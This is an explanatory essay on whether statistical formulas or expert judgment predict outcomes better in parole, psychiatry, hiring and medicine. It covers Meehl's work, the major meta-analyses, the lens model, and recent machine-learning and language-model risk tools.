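# Clinical versus actuarial prediction and the case for deferring to human judgment on the spot

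## What is being compared when a formula is set against an expert?

Parole boards, psychiatrists, admissions officers and other professionals have to predict what will happen to a particular person. They can weigh the facts of the case in their heads or apply a fixed rule to them. Psychologists and sociologists have compared the accuracy of the two methods since the 1920s, usually calling them clinical and actuarial (or statistical) prediction. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known statement of the problem in a 1954 book. In most comparisons, the rule has been at least as accurate as the expert.

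These results bear on a common argument for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. According to this argument, that person knows things about the situation that nobody can write down, and that a rule therefore can't use. A nurse who senses that a patient is about to get worse, or a loan officer who distrusts an applicant with a clean file, seems to know something the form doesn't record.

Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person can act on but cannot fully state. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". One of his examples is the face of an acquaintance. Any description of it would fit millions of strangers, yet you would pick the acquaintance out from all of them at a glance. He argued that we attend to the whole face and use its features as clues without focusing on them, and that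 a feature stops working as a clue once we do focus on it. He thought diagnosis worked the same way. Textbooks list the symptoms of a disease, but a student learns to recognise the disease at the bedside, under a teacher, and goes on improving with practice.

Even if Polanyi is right that experts know more than they can say, they still have to turn what they know into a forecast, and they may do that badly.

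### Two ways of combining the same facts

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as informal contemplation of the facts, sometimes with discussion among colleagues. The term also covers judgments made outside the clinic, such as those of an admissions committee reading files. Mechanical prediction combines the facts by a fixed procedure, so the same data always give the same answer. Actuarial prediction is mechanical prediction whose rule is based on the recorded outcomes of past cases, as a life insurer's table is based on past deaths. A rule can be mechanical without being actuarial. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives the example of a tax credit that depends on an income threshold.

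A cue is any piece of information about the case that a judge or a formula can use, such as age, a test score or an interviewer's rating. The criterion is the outcome that researchers later check the prediction against.

The comparison is between ways of combining cues, regardless of who collects them, and much of the resistance to formulas seems to come from missing this. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook on the subject, uses heart disease as an example. Cardiologists name the features they look for in an electrocardiogram, and they may continue to rate those features on each chart. A statistical model then takes over the last step, using the ratings to make a prognosis.

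The cues in a formula do not have to be hard facts either. In 1941 Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Grove and Meehl report that some items required interpretation, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. The scale correctly predicted the result for 90% of the patients who went into remission, and the psychiatric staff did so for 52%.

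A study that Meehl described in 1954 separates the two steps more cleanly. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the passage. Skilled case readers rated several fairly complex factors from the records of clients' first interviews, and a crude formula combined the ratings to predict each client's later "movement", or progress. The formula's validity, meaning the correlation between its predictions and the clients' actual progress, was .62, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none. The same readers also made their own yes-or-no forecasts from the same interviews, but those forecasts had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another. They had picked up useful information in the interviews, but they lost it when they combined it themselves.

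The figure of .62 overstates the formula's validity because it comes from the cases the researchers used to build it. Any rule fitted to one set of cases partly fits chance patterns in those cases. Cross-validation addresses this by testing the rule on cases not used to build it. On 47 such cases, the validity fell to .52.

### Meehl's question and its start in parole

Meehl asked whether clinicians or statistical formulas predict more accurately when both have a fixed body of data about a person and must choose among a few possible outcomes. He thought expertise was indispensable in open-ended clinical work and did not claim that statistics could take over there.

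In the 1940s many psychologists doubted that the question made sense. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who objected that a reoffending rate of 80% among delinquents from broken homes does not give this delinquent an 80% chance of reoffending, because he either will or will not reoffend, for causes particular to his life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this sort of objection by arguing that if every patient were unique in the relevant sense, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be worthless too. Meehl's eventual view was closer to Hill's than to Allport's.

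By then sociologists had been making such forecasts for two decades. Illinois prisoners in the 1920s served indeterminate sentences, and parole boards had wide latitude over how long they stayed in prison, as *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* recounts. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. He used 21 facts about each man, such as the type of offence, his nationality and the number of his associates. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, explains that a man got one point for each fact that put him in a subgroup with a lower violation rate than the average. Burgess added up the points without weighting them. In his published table, which covers 1,000 men, one of the 68 men with 16 points or more violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 with two to four points.

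Two prison psychiatrists had also made forecasts, and Burgess compared their hit rates, the share of predictions that turn out correct, with the formula's. When the psychiatrists predicted success they were right 85% and 80% of the time, and when they predicted failure, 30% and 51%. Meehl reported the formula's hit rates for success and failure as 76% and 69%, while Recht reports 86% and 51%. Both pairs come from the same table but use different cutoffs. Meehl's figures result from predicting failure for every man with fewer than seven points, and Recht's from predicting it for every man with fewer than ten. The psychiatrists' hit rates exclude the cases they marked "doubtful", and nobody knows how many there were.

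A hit rate therefore means little without knowing the cutoff and how common the outcome is. About 285 of the 1,000 men violated parole. Predicting success for all of them would have been right about 72% of the time, and Burgess's table, with a cutoff of seven points, was right 76% of the time. Schuessler reports a later review of 22 published parole tables, which on average removed only 16% of the errors made by such a blanket guess, so a formula can be more accurate than the psychiatrist and still predict poorly.

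Meehl wanted a fair comparison to give both sides the same data and to test the rule on new cases. Studies have often broken the first condition, nearly always in the expert's favour. In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-term grades from high school rank and an aptitude test. The counsellors also had other test scores, an eight-page form completed by the student, and an interview. Even with this extra information, they predicted no better than the equation. The validities for women were .69 for the counsellors and .70 for the equation, and for men they were .35 and .45. Meehl counted this in 1954 as no significant difference, but Grove and Meehl later called the gap for men significant.

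The expert's extra information makes these comparisons useful for assessing the argument for deferring to the person on the spot, because it can include private information, which is whatever that person can observe and the formula does not receive. A test that gives both sides the same data excludes private information. Sarbin's test allowed it, since each counsellor met the student and could use anything learned in the meeting. Grove and Meehl collected 136 studies and found none in which the formula had more data than the expert, while in a majority the expert had more. The extra data may explain why an expert wins such a comparison, but having less data than the formula cannot explain why an expert ties or loses.

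Burgess's own study does not meet the second condition, because according to Schuessler he derived the points from the records of the same men he then scored. Grove and Meehl think this matters little because the sample was so large and the weights were not fitted. But later parole tables had trouble with new cases. Sanders built one from data on 5,683 federal prisoners and tested it on 2,838 more released over the following six months. Violation rates followed the score closely in the first group but erratically in the second. An Illinois table from 1938 overstated the violation rates of men paroled in 1939 and 1940 by about 13% on average, because violations had become less common at every score. Testing a rule on new cases from the same years can show whether it has fitted noise, but not whether it will still hold after conditions change.

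### One comparison worked through

*Diagnosticians vs. diagnostic signs* (Goldberg, 1965) reports a comparison that meets both conditions. The task was to distinguish patients with a psychosis, who have lost touch with reality, from patients with a neurosis, an older term for anxiety, obsessions and similar troubles in which people stay in touch with reality. The cues were 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire of true-or-false statements about oneself. The criterion was the diagnosis the patient's hospital or clinic had made.

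Goldberg's rule uses five of the 11 scores:

L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

The L scale picks up implausibly virtuous answers. The others are named paranoia (Pa), schizophrenia (Sc), hysteria (Hy) and psychasthenia (Pt), which is roughly anxious, obsessive worry. A clerk could apply the rule by adding the first three scores and subtracting the last two. A total of 45 or more is classified as "psychotic", and anything lower as "neurotic". An invented patient who scores 50, 70 and 75 on the first three scales and 60 and 65 on the last two has a total of 195 − 125 = 70, which counts as psychotic. Another who scores 50, 55 and 60, then 75 and 75, has a total of 15 and counts as neurotic.

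Meehl had collected 861 profiles from seven hospitals and clinics, none of them used to build the rule, and had asked 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience to judge every one. The rule was right for 70% of the patients. The psychologists averaged 62%, or about 70 fewer patients, and the best of them reached 67%. Since 47% of the patients were psychotic, calling everybody neurotic would have been right for 53%.

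*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) uses the same data and reports validities of .44 for the rule, .39 for the best judge and .28 for the typical judge. The psychologists had rated each profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The validities are correlations, so they do not depend on how common a judge thinks psychosis is. The rule beat the typical judge in six of the seven samples. At least one psychologist beat the rule in three of the seven, but the most accurate judge changed from sample to sample, so a hospital could not have known in advance whom to trust.

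Meehl had picked this task because it should have suited the experts. MMPI users believed that one has to read a profile as a whole because the meaning of each scale depends on the others, much as Polanyi describes reading a face. Yet adding and subtracting single scales was not a poor substitute for reading the whole profile.

The result is limited, though, because clinicians produced the criterion and the psychologists judged profiles on paper without meeting the patients. The study therefore shows which method combined 11 numbers better, but not what a psychologist might have noticed in person.

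### Observations, opinions and decisions

Suppose a psychologist interviews a prisoner who is up for parole and comes away uneasy. The parole board can use her observations, such as that he contradicted himself about his last job and that she rates his hostility four out of five. Once she has written these down, a formula can use them like any other cues. The board can also treat her opinion that he will probably violate parole as one more piece of evidence, weighted by how accurate her past opinions have been. Or it can let her judgment settle the matter, and only then is it deferring to her. If a formula has already recommended release and she keeps him in prison anyway, her decision is an override.

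An expert whose knowledge is tacit may be unable to say which observations made her uneasy, but she can still give her opinion. Polanyi tells how Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold, then recognised him in a film that showed him walking about. Fuchs could identify Gold without explaining what he recognised in the walk, and his interrogators could weigh that identification without letting him decide anything.

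Ferris Laune, an early parole researcher, turned such opinions into data. He held that intimate knowledge of a man could supplement or even replace the facts in the prison record, and in 1934 he asked several inmates for their hunches about 150 fellow prisoners they knew. Few judges would have been better placed to observe these men. By 1950, other researchers could compare the hunches with how 110 of the men had behaved on parole. According to Schuessler, the hunches predicted slightly less well than Burgess's scores, and neither did much better than making the same guess for every man based on the overall rate. This was one small study, and inmates are not trained observers. The check was possible only because Laune had recorded the hunches as evidence instead of letting the inmates decide who was released.

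Goldberg argued in 1970 that wherever good records of outcomes exist, the expert should give up the decision altogether and work as a scientist, finding new cues and better ways of combining them. The standard reason for hesitating is Meehl's own example of a man with a broken leg, a rare fact that no formula contains. But tacit knowledge alone is not enough reason for a parole board to defer to its psychologist, because the board could record her unease and give it a weight. To justify leaving the decision with her, one must also show that she weighs her unease against the rest of the file more accurately than a rule would.

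## How often, and by how much, do formulas match or beat experts?

The result of any one comparison depends on which experts took part and how good the formula was, so a parole board cannot tell from Goldberg's 29 clinicians or Sarbin's counsellors whether its own psychologist weighs a case better than a rule would. Psychologists have therefore pooled the comparisons several times, at first by counting how many each method won and later by meta-analysis, which converts each study's result to a common scale and averages the results.

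Meehl had only about 20 comparisons to count in 1954. He scored one as a win for the clinicians, but Grove and Meehl later noted that it relied on inflated statistics and should have counted as a tie. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer reviewed 45 studies and sorted them by whether people or instruments had collected the data and whether people or a formula had combined them. Formulas combined the data at least as well as people did, regardless of how the data had been collected. The best predictions came from formulas that used both test scores and human ratings, which is a reason to keep using interviewers' ratings as inputs to a formula that makes the forecast.

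### The 136 studies

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the synthesis that later writers usually cite. It covers 136 studies that predicted something about people's health or behaviour and reported the accuracy of both an expert and a mechanical rule. The formula was notably more accurate in 63 studies, the expert was notably more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. "Notably" means a lead of about nine or ten percentage points in hit rate, such as 60% correct against 50%. On average the formula was about 10% more accurate.

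Later summaries often round these numbers in the formula's favour. Meehl's 1996 preface to his book, reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, says experts won in "not more than 5 percent" of studies, but they won in 8 out of 136, which is nearly 6%. More importantly, almost half the studies ended close to a tie, so it is safer to say that formulas seldom lose to experts than to say that they beat them.

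The implications of a tie depend on the decision. A hospital that wants to save its psychologists' time can take a tie as a good reason to use the formula. A tie also weakens the argument that the psychologist should decide because she knows more about the patient, since whatever she knew beyond the formula's cues did not make her forecasts more accurate overall. It doesn't show whether she knew nothing useful or knew something useful but lost the benefit by weighing the rest of the file badly.

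Across the 136 studies, giving the expert more data than the formula made no visible difference to the formula's average lead. Grove and colleagues compared the studies in which the expert had extra data with those in which he did not. The lead was 0.10 in one group and 0.11 in the other, on a scale where 0.1 is roughly the nine or ten points that count as notable. Experts had more data in seven of the eight studies they won, but they also had more data in a majority of all the studies. If the true share were six in ten, for instance, the expert would have more data in at least seven of eight randomly chosen studies about one time in ten.

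The other result concerns interviews, where a person on the spot has the best chance of noticing what no form records. The formula's lead averaged 0.224 when the experts had access to an interview, about three times the 0.070 it averaged when they did not. Interviews were not assigned to studies at random, so the studies with interviews may have differed in other ways, such as having harder outcomes to predict. Interviews can still be informative, since Meehl's case readers got useful ratings out of theirs. But if tacit knowledge gained face to face usually improved forecasts, the formula's lead should have been smaller in the studies with interviews.

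### Mental health and offending

Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, asked the same question about mental health practitioners only. They drew 92 separate results from 67 studies spanning 56 years of research. In the 48 results that met their strictest criteria, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinicians. Taken literally, that is a relative gain, so if clinicians were right 60% of the time, statistical methods would be right about 68% of the time. The difference varied with what was being predicted, the setting, the kind of formula, and how much information the clinicians and the formulas had. *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, a Palo Alto University guide for forensic psychologists, gives their figure for violent or criminal behaviour as 17%.

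Much of the older evidence on offending is weak, however. In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (2021), Viljoen and colleagues examined nine earlier reviews, six of them meta-analyses. About two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, 89% had serious flaws, and many used a proxy for a clinician's judgment instead of measuring it directly. Averaging the studies' results in a meta-analysis does not correct these flaws.

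The same group then ran a new meta-analysis and registered its methods in advance, so that they could not adjust them to suit the results. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) included only studies that directly compared a tool with unstructured judgment. There were 31, covering 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools' total scores predicted violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind significantly better than the unstructured judgments did. This result held after the researchers allowed for risk of bias, and across different populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome. The old conclusion, as it applies to offending, is now supported by a much better test than the original one.

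Forensic psychologists also use a method between a formula and unstructured judgment, called structured professional judgment. An evaluator rates each item on a list of risk factors that research has linked to violence, then gives an overall rating of risk without adding up the items. Palo Alto University describes a 2008 survey by Guy of 113 studies, in which these overall ratings predicted about as well as actuarial instruments. If so, an expert who has to consider the right cues one by one may lose little accuracy by weighing them herself. Experts in the studies of unstructured judgment might have done worse largely because they attended to the wrong cues, or to different cues in different cases.

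One should discount some of these figures because, according to the same guide, studies by a tool's designers reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies did. A tool can also beat unaided judgment and still be wrong about many people. Fazel and colleagues analysed tools in 73 samples and found that 41% of the people whom violence tools rated as high risk went on to offend violently, while 91% of those rated as low risk did not. If a board detained everyone rated as high risk, most of the people it held would not have been violent.

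### Hiring and admissions

Employers and universities make far more of these predictions than parole boards do, and they usually have more information about the applicant. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. They included only studies in which an expert and a formula predicted the same criterion from the same cues, or as close to the same as possible, and the formula never had a cue that the expert lacked. They also excluded formulas whose builders had first checked which cues worked, because that would give the formula an unfair advantage.

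Many of the remaining formulas had weights fitted to the same cases used to test them, and Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. The milder correction suits an employer that keeps refining its weights as new data come in. The stricter one estimates how well a formula would predict if the employer set the weights using one batch of applicants and reused them on the next.

| Criterion | Samples | Formula, milder correction | Formula, stricter correction | Expert |
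|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .44 | .40 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | 6 | .58 | .56 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .47 | .46 | .46 |

For job performance, the formula's validity was more than 50% higher than the expert's under the milder correction and about 43% higher under the stricter one. Kuncel and colleagues calculate that an employer that hires three in ten applicants and combines the information holistically loses about a quarter of the improvement in hiring that its tests and interviews could have brought. The formula's validity of .44 is still modest, accounting for only about a fifth of the differences in performance between workers.

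The formula's lead disappears for two of the criteria under the stricter correction. One of these, the academic criterion, covers faculty evaluations, comprehensive exams and whether students finished their degrees, and its three studies disagree. The formula did better in two of them, with validities of .50 against .42 and .40 against .19. In the third, by Robertson and Hall in 1964, faculty ratings reached a validity of .74 and the formula only .54. The faculty also had a measure of the students' achievement that the formula did not use. This kind of result would support relying on local knowledge, but the study had only 38 students. In the other 24 samples the formula was ahead before any correction, though sometimes barely, as with Sarbin's women students.

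The experts in these studies knew the jobs and the organisations, had extensive information about each applicant, and in many cases had more of it than the formula. Assessors at company assessment centres, for instance, had watched candidates work through exercises and sometimes discussed them as a group before rating them. The formulas did well using scores from those same exercises, so the assessors had gathered good information, as we would expect from Sawyer's tallies. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that experts should spend their time collecting information about candidates and leave combining it to a formula.

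### Medical diagnosis

Doctors have more reason to object, because they examine the patient and, for many conditions, a scan or laboratory test later shows whether they were right. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 31 studies that compared doctors with such rules, which typically turn a few symptoms and signs into a score. Nine studies concerned pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and six concerned clots in the deep veins. The others covered conditions including sore throats, ankle fractures and malaria.

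The criteria for including studies were in some ways stricter than in the earlier syntheses. Each study had to compare the doctor and the rule on the same patients at about the same point, check both against an objective standard, and test the rule on a different population from the one used to build it. Sanders and colleagues compared the share of patients each method would clear, meaning classify as free of the disease, and the share of cleared patients who actually had it, rather than reducing accuracy to one number. Clearing more patients spares them tests and treatment, but each missed case may be dangerous.

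The 31 studies yielded 46 comparisons. In 36 of them, the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of cases, and in 9 of those 36 the rule also cleared more patients. The rule missed more cases in 8 comparisons and fewer in 2, but only by clearing fewer patients in those 2. Sanders and colleagues concluded that rules are rarely superior to clinical judgment, and that the differences mostly come from using different thresholds for calling someone ill.

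One of their studies shows how that works. Kabrhel and colleagues looked at 607 emergency patients, 61 of whom turned out to have a pulmonary embolism. The doctors' judgment would have cleared 73% of the patients, and 6.3% of those cleared had a clot. A rule called the Wells score, with its lower cutoff, would have cleared only 54%, with 4.0% missed. It looks safer than the doctors and more wasteful. With the higher cutoff the same score would have cleared 74%, with 5.5% missed, which is almost exactly the doctors' performance. The score and the patients are the same in both cases, and only the cutoff has moved. (The Wells score is also a slightly odd opponent for clinical judgment, because one of its cues is the doctor's own opinion on whether some other diagnosis is likelier.)

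Penaloza and colleagues compared doctors with another embolism rule, the revised Geneva score, in 1,038 emergency patients. The doctors cleared 43% of the patients, and 7.6% of those they cleared had an embolism. The rule cleared 26%, and 13.0% of those had one. A difference in thresholds does not explain the rule's worse result, because it cleared fewer patients and still missed embolisms in a larger share of them.

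### How both reviews can be right

Grove and colleagues reported that formulas did notably better than experts in 63 studies and notably worse in 8. Sanders and colleagues found almost no rules that were clearly better than doctors. The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because both reviews contain many near-ties.

They also used different standards of success. A hit rate counts both kinds of error equally, so a rule can score very well or very badly depending on its purpose. Kline and colleagues tested a rule for deciding which patients could safely skip further tests for a pulmonary embolism. Only 7% of their 8,138 patients had one. The rule would have cleared 24% of patients, of whom 1.3% had an embolism, while the doctors would have cleared 67%, of whom 3.0% had one. The doctors' hit rate would be about 69% and the rule's about 30%. But clearing every patient would score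 93%, so hit rate is a poor basis for an emergency department's choice. Sanders and colleagues treat the result as a trade-off, and the better option depends on how bad a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary scan.

Sample size affects the medical tally too. Sanders and colleagues called two results similar when a statistical test found no significant difference between them, but missed cases are often so few that the test had little chance of finding one. One ankle study had 18 patients, three of them with fractures. In a tuberculosis study, the doctors missed 4.5% of cases among the patients they cleared and the rule missed none, but the results counted as similar because only 11 patients had the disease. Grove and colleagues instead used a fixed size of difference to separate wins from ties, so a small study that they count as a win can easily be a tie under the test Sanders and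 colleagues used.

The doctors also had help. In 33 of the 46 comparisons they had filled in a structured form about the patient, which often listed the same signs that the rule used, and in another 5 they had access to the rule's result. Such a form probably makes doctors more accurate, much as the checklist does in structured professional judgment. These comparisons are therefore weaker evidence about doctors who work only from impressions.

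Finally, most of the medical studies had design problems, which could favour either the rule or the doctors. Sanders and colleagues rated 27 of the 31 as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Researchers often calculated the rule's result afterwards, possibly knowing who had been ill, which would favour the rule. But doctors in the ankle studies often knew that every patient would be X-rayed anyway, so they risked nothing by saying that an X-ray was unnecessary. In two of those three studies, the doctors seemed far more sparing with X-rays than the rule. In a French trial that randomised how the actual decision was made, emergency doctors X-rayed 99.6% of patients, against 79% under the rule. A doctor's stated judgment in a study may be a poor guide to what the same doctor does when she would be responsible for a missed fracture.

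Even so, some of the difference between medicine and the other fields seems to be real. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies of prognosis. Most measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who goes on to have the outcome received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score .50 and perfect prediction 1. The AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, so a difference in thresholds cannot affect it. The median AUC was .73 for the models and .71 for the clinicians. Of 124 direct comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the models and 35 favoured the clinicians.

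The experts did much better here than in Grove's 136 studies, although 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias. Doctors did less well at calibration, which means giving probabilities that match how often things happen. If a doctor is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk of dying will die. Only four studies compared doctors and models on calibration, and the models did better. A clinician may therefore know which of two patients is in more danger but misjudge how much danger each is in. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, a review of 34 studies with 33,657 patients, found the same pattern in surgeons' overall impressions, or "gestalt". Surgeons were good at telling which patients were more likely to die but consistently overestimated the risk. Scoring tools generally did better than the surgeons, and tools that included the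 surgeon's impression as an input did best.

The surgeons' impressions evidently contained information that the scores did not. This is better evidence for private or tacit knowledge than anything in the hiring studies, but someone found it by entering the impressions into a formula.

### Current AI models

Most of the rules in the syntheses above are simple sums like Burgess's and Goldberg's, or regression equations, in which a computer fits one weight to each cue. Researchers now also use machine learning, in which software searches past cases for the combinations of cues that best fit the outcomes. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, searched the literature up to September 2025 and found 40 such models. These are still actuarial, even if nobody could apply them by hand. Their AUCs ran from .50, which is no better than chance, to .98. Only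 about a fifth of the studies reported calibration, so for most of the models a board would not know whether about 30% of the people given a predicted risk of 30% would become violent.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are further from what Meehl had in mind. Their developers train them mainly on text, so a general-purpose model asked about a prisoner does not apply a table of what happened to earlier prisoners, and by the definitions used here it is not an actuarial method. It may not even be a mechanical one, since the same question can produce different answers unless the operator fixes the model version and its settings. Nobody has to choose the cues beforehand either. Given the whole case file, including interview notes, the model both selects the relevant facts and combines them, which were separate steps in Goldberg's or Sarbin's study. If such a model predicts better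 than a psychologist, that does not confirm Meehl's claim about simple rules. The result is closer to finding that one psychologist, working only from the file, predicts better than another.

A 2025 pilot study, *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, compared language models with human experts on invented case descriptions. Both used the HCR-20, a checklist for structured professional judgment, so the study did not test unaided experts. The models agreed with one another more than the experts did, gave higher overall risk scores, and put more emphasis on a person's history and other fixed factors. Because the offenders were fictional, there was no later behaviour to show whether the models' scores were more accurate than the experts'. The models' agreement doesn't show this either, since several models could share the same mistake. If release depended on a fixed cutoff,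 the higher scores would keep more people locked up.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled trials that compared doctors using a language model with the model alone. The doctors had the final say, but they did not always outperform the model. If their additional knowledge were reliably useful, and they combined it well with the model's answer, they should have done better each time. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

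## Why do simple rules do so well?

Experts who do no better than a formula often have more information about the case than the formula uses, so they must be losing accuracy somewhere. They may weigh the cues badly or inconsistently from day to day, and the additional information they notice may not make up for these errors. Psychologists use a mathematical model called the lens model to estimate the size of each effect.

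### The lens model

Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who devised the lens model, studied how people judge things they can't observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather. A forecaster has to rely on imperfect cues, such as today's temperature and rainfall. The Brunswik Society (2025) compares these cues to a lens through which the forecaster views the weather. The forecaster's predictions are accurate to the extent that they are related to the cues in the same way as the actual weather is.

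*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates this with a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was once untreatable. Pathologists examined patients' biopsy slides, rated nine features of each and judged how severe the disease was. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn then compared their judgments with how long the patients had lived. From such data a researcher can work out two weighted sums of the nine ratings, one that best predicts survival and another that best predicts a particular pathologist's judgments, which makes it a model of the judge.

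An equation from 1964 links the judge's accuracy to the two formulas:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

The term on the left, r_a, is the judge's validity, here the correlation between a pathologist's judgments and the patients' survival. R_e is the validity of the best weighted sum, so it measures how well anyone could predict the outcome by adding up these cues. R_s is the correlation between the pathologist's actual judgments and those his own model would produce, and it is high if he weighs the cues much the same way each time. G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas, and it is high if his usual weights lead to much the same predictions as the best ones.

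C is the nearest thing in this research to a measure of tacit knowledge, or what experts know beyond the recorded cues. Some patients live longer than the best formula predicts, and some slides alarm the pathologist less than his usual weights would imply. C is the correlation between these two sets of deviations. If the patients he was unexpectedly hopeful about tend to be the ones who did unexpectedly well, C is positive, and he is responding to something that neither weighted sum contains. It might be a feature that nobody rated, or a pattern among the rated features that a sum can't express.

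Suppose R_e is .6, R_s is .8, G is .9 and C is zero. The judge's validity is then .9 × .6 × .8, or about .43. A formula that applied his usual weights in every case would have an R_s of 1 and a validity of .54, and the best formula would reach .60. The judge therefore loses more validity by applying his weights inconsistently than by having slightly wrong weights.

He could make up the difference by knowing something the formulas miss. With these numbers the two square roots are .8 and .6, so every .10 of C adds about .05 to his validity. He would need a C of about .23 to match his own model and about .35 to match the best formula. The square roots also mean that a judge who followed fixed weights perfectly could gain nothing from C, because he would have to depart from the weights to act on anything else.

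### What experts know beyond the cues

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled lens model studies from 78 papers, covering 259 different tasks. The published version (2008) covers 249. Kaufmann (2009), in *Flesh on the bones*, analysed a smaller set and broke it down by field.

| Tasks or judges | Average C | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | .05 | Karelaia and Hogarth |
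| Novices | .03 | Karelaia and Hogarth |
| Experts | .17 | Karelaia and Hogarth |
| Researchers supplied the cues | .03 | Karelaia and Hogarth |
| Judges had to find the cues | .13 | Karelaia and Hogarth |
| All tasks | .08 | Kaufmann |
| Medicine | .19 | Kaufmann |
| Business | .07 | Kaufmann |
| Education | .02 | Kaufmann |
| Psychology | .00 | Kaufmann |
| Other fields | .04 | Kaufmann |

None of these averages comes near .35. Even the medical figure would raise the judge's validity in the example only to .52, just below that of his own model. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) had gone further in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, calling this leftover part of judgment unrelated to accuracy. That now looks slightly too strong, because the experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's data had an average validity of .49 and, according to the equation, roughly .06 of that comes from C.

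The same experts would have needed a C of about .86 to match the best formula, whose validity averaged .74. But that comparison makes the formula look better than it is, because researchers often calculate R_e without cross-validation. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, list two studies in which clinicians predicted violence by 40 psychiatric patients from 19 cues. According to Dawes and colleagues, the share of variation a regression will explain by chance is the number of cues divided by one less than the number of cases. For 19 cues and 40 patients that is 19/39, or about half, so cues unrelated to violence could be expected to produce an R_e of about .70.

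C was higher when judges had to find the cues themselves, which is closer to a bedside nurse's position than reading numbers off a sheet. Karelaia and Hogarth think these judges were using information the researchers had left out of their formulas. In tasks with more than three cues, the judges' validity averaged .62 when they found the cues and .46 when they were given them. But the tasks differed, and those in which judges had to find the cues may have been easier.

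The medical figure fits doctors' better results against formulas, but it depends heavily on one study. Of the 258 judges in Kaufmann's medical tasks, 123 appear to be physicians who estimated intensive-care patients' circulatory state. Some of the others were psychologists reading questionnaire profiles. Kaufmann also found no statistical evidence that C differed between fields by more than chance.

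A low C is limited evidence against tacit knowledge, because C captures only the knowledge that showed up in people's judgments on tasks that researchers chose. Most of the judges in Kaufmann and Wittmann's studies worked from written profiles, so they had no chance to notice a tremor, for example. Where laboratory papers gave no value for C, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed that it was zero, which was reasonable for artificial tasks but is not evidence about judgment on a ward or in a prison. Rare facts also tend to be missed. Judges in their data made 88 judgments on average, and a decisive fact that occurs in one case in 200 would be missing from about two thirds of samples of that size. Luck in the outcomes and carelessness in the judgments push C further toward zero.

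A high C would not prove that the expert had private information either, because he might be using the recorded cues in a way that a weighted sum misses. For instance, he might treat a high score as alarming only in young patients. A more flexible formula fitted to the same data could capture that pattern.

### Inconsistency and the model of the judge

Professionals who judge the same cases twice do not always reach the same judgments. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann cite an average correlation of .78 between the two sets. A formula always gives the same answer for the same case, and this consistency alone gives it an advantage over a person who weights the information equally well.

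Goldberg tested this in 1970 on the 29 psychologists who had read the MMPI profiles. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses, and found that the typical model was slightly more valid than the psychologist it imitated. Although the model was built only from the psychologist's own judgments, it could improve on them because averaging over hundreds of ratings removes his lapses and leaves the way he usually weighed the scores.

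Later studies mostly found the same. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the models of the judges had an average validity of .64, compared with .55 for the judges themselves. Kaufmann and Wittmann, who excluded studies in which judges received feedback, found that the model did better than the judges in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average lead of .07. The largest exceptions among the remaining ten came from a study in which people estimated patients' IQs from an inkblot test. The clinicians beat their models by .14 and .17, but five students beat theirs by .19, so expertise is unlikely to explain these exceptions.

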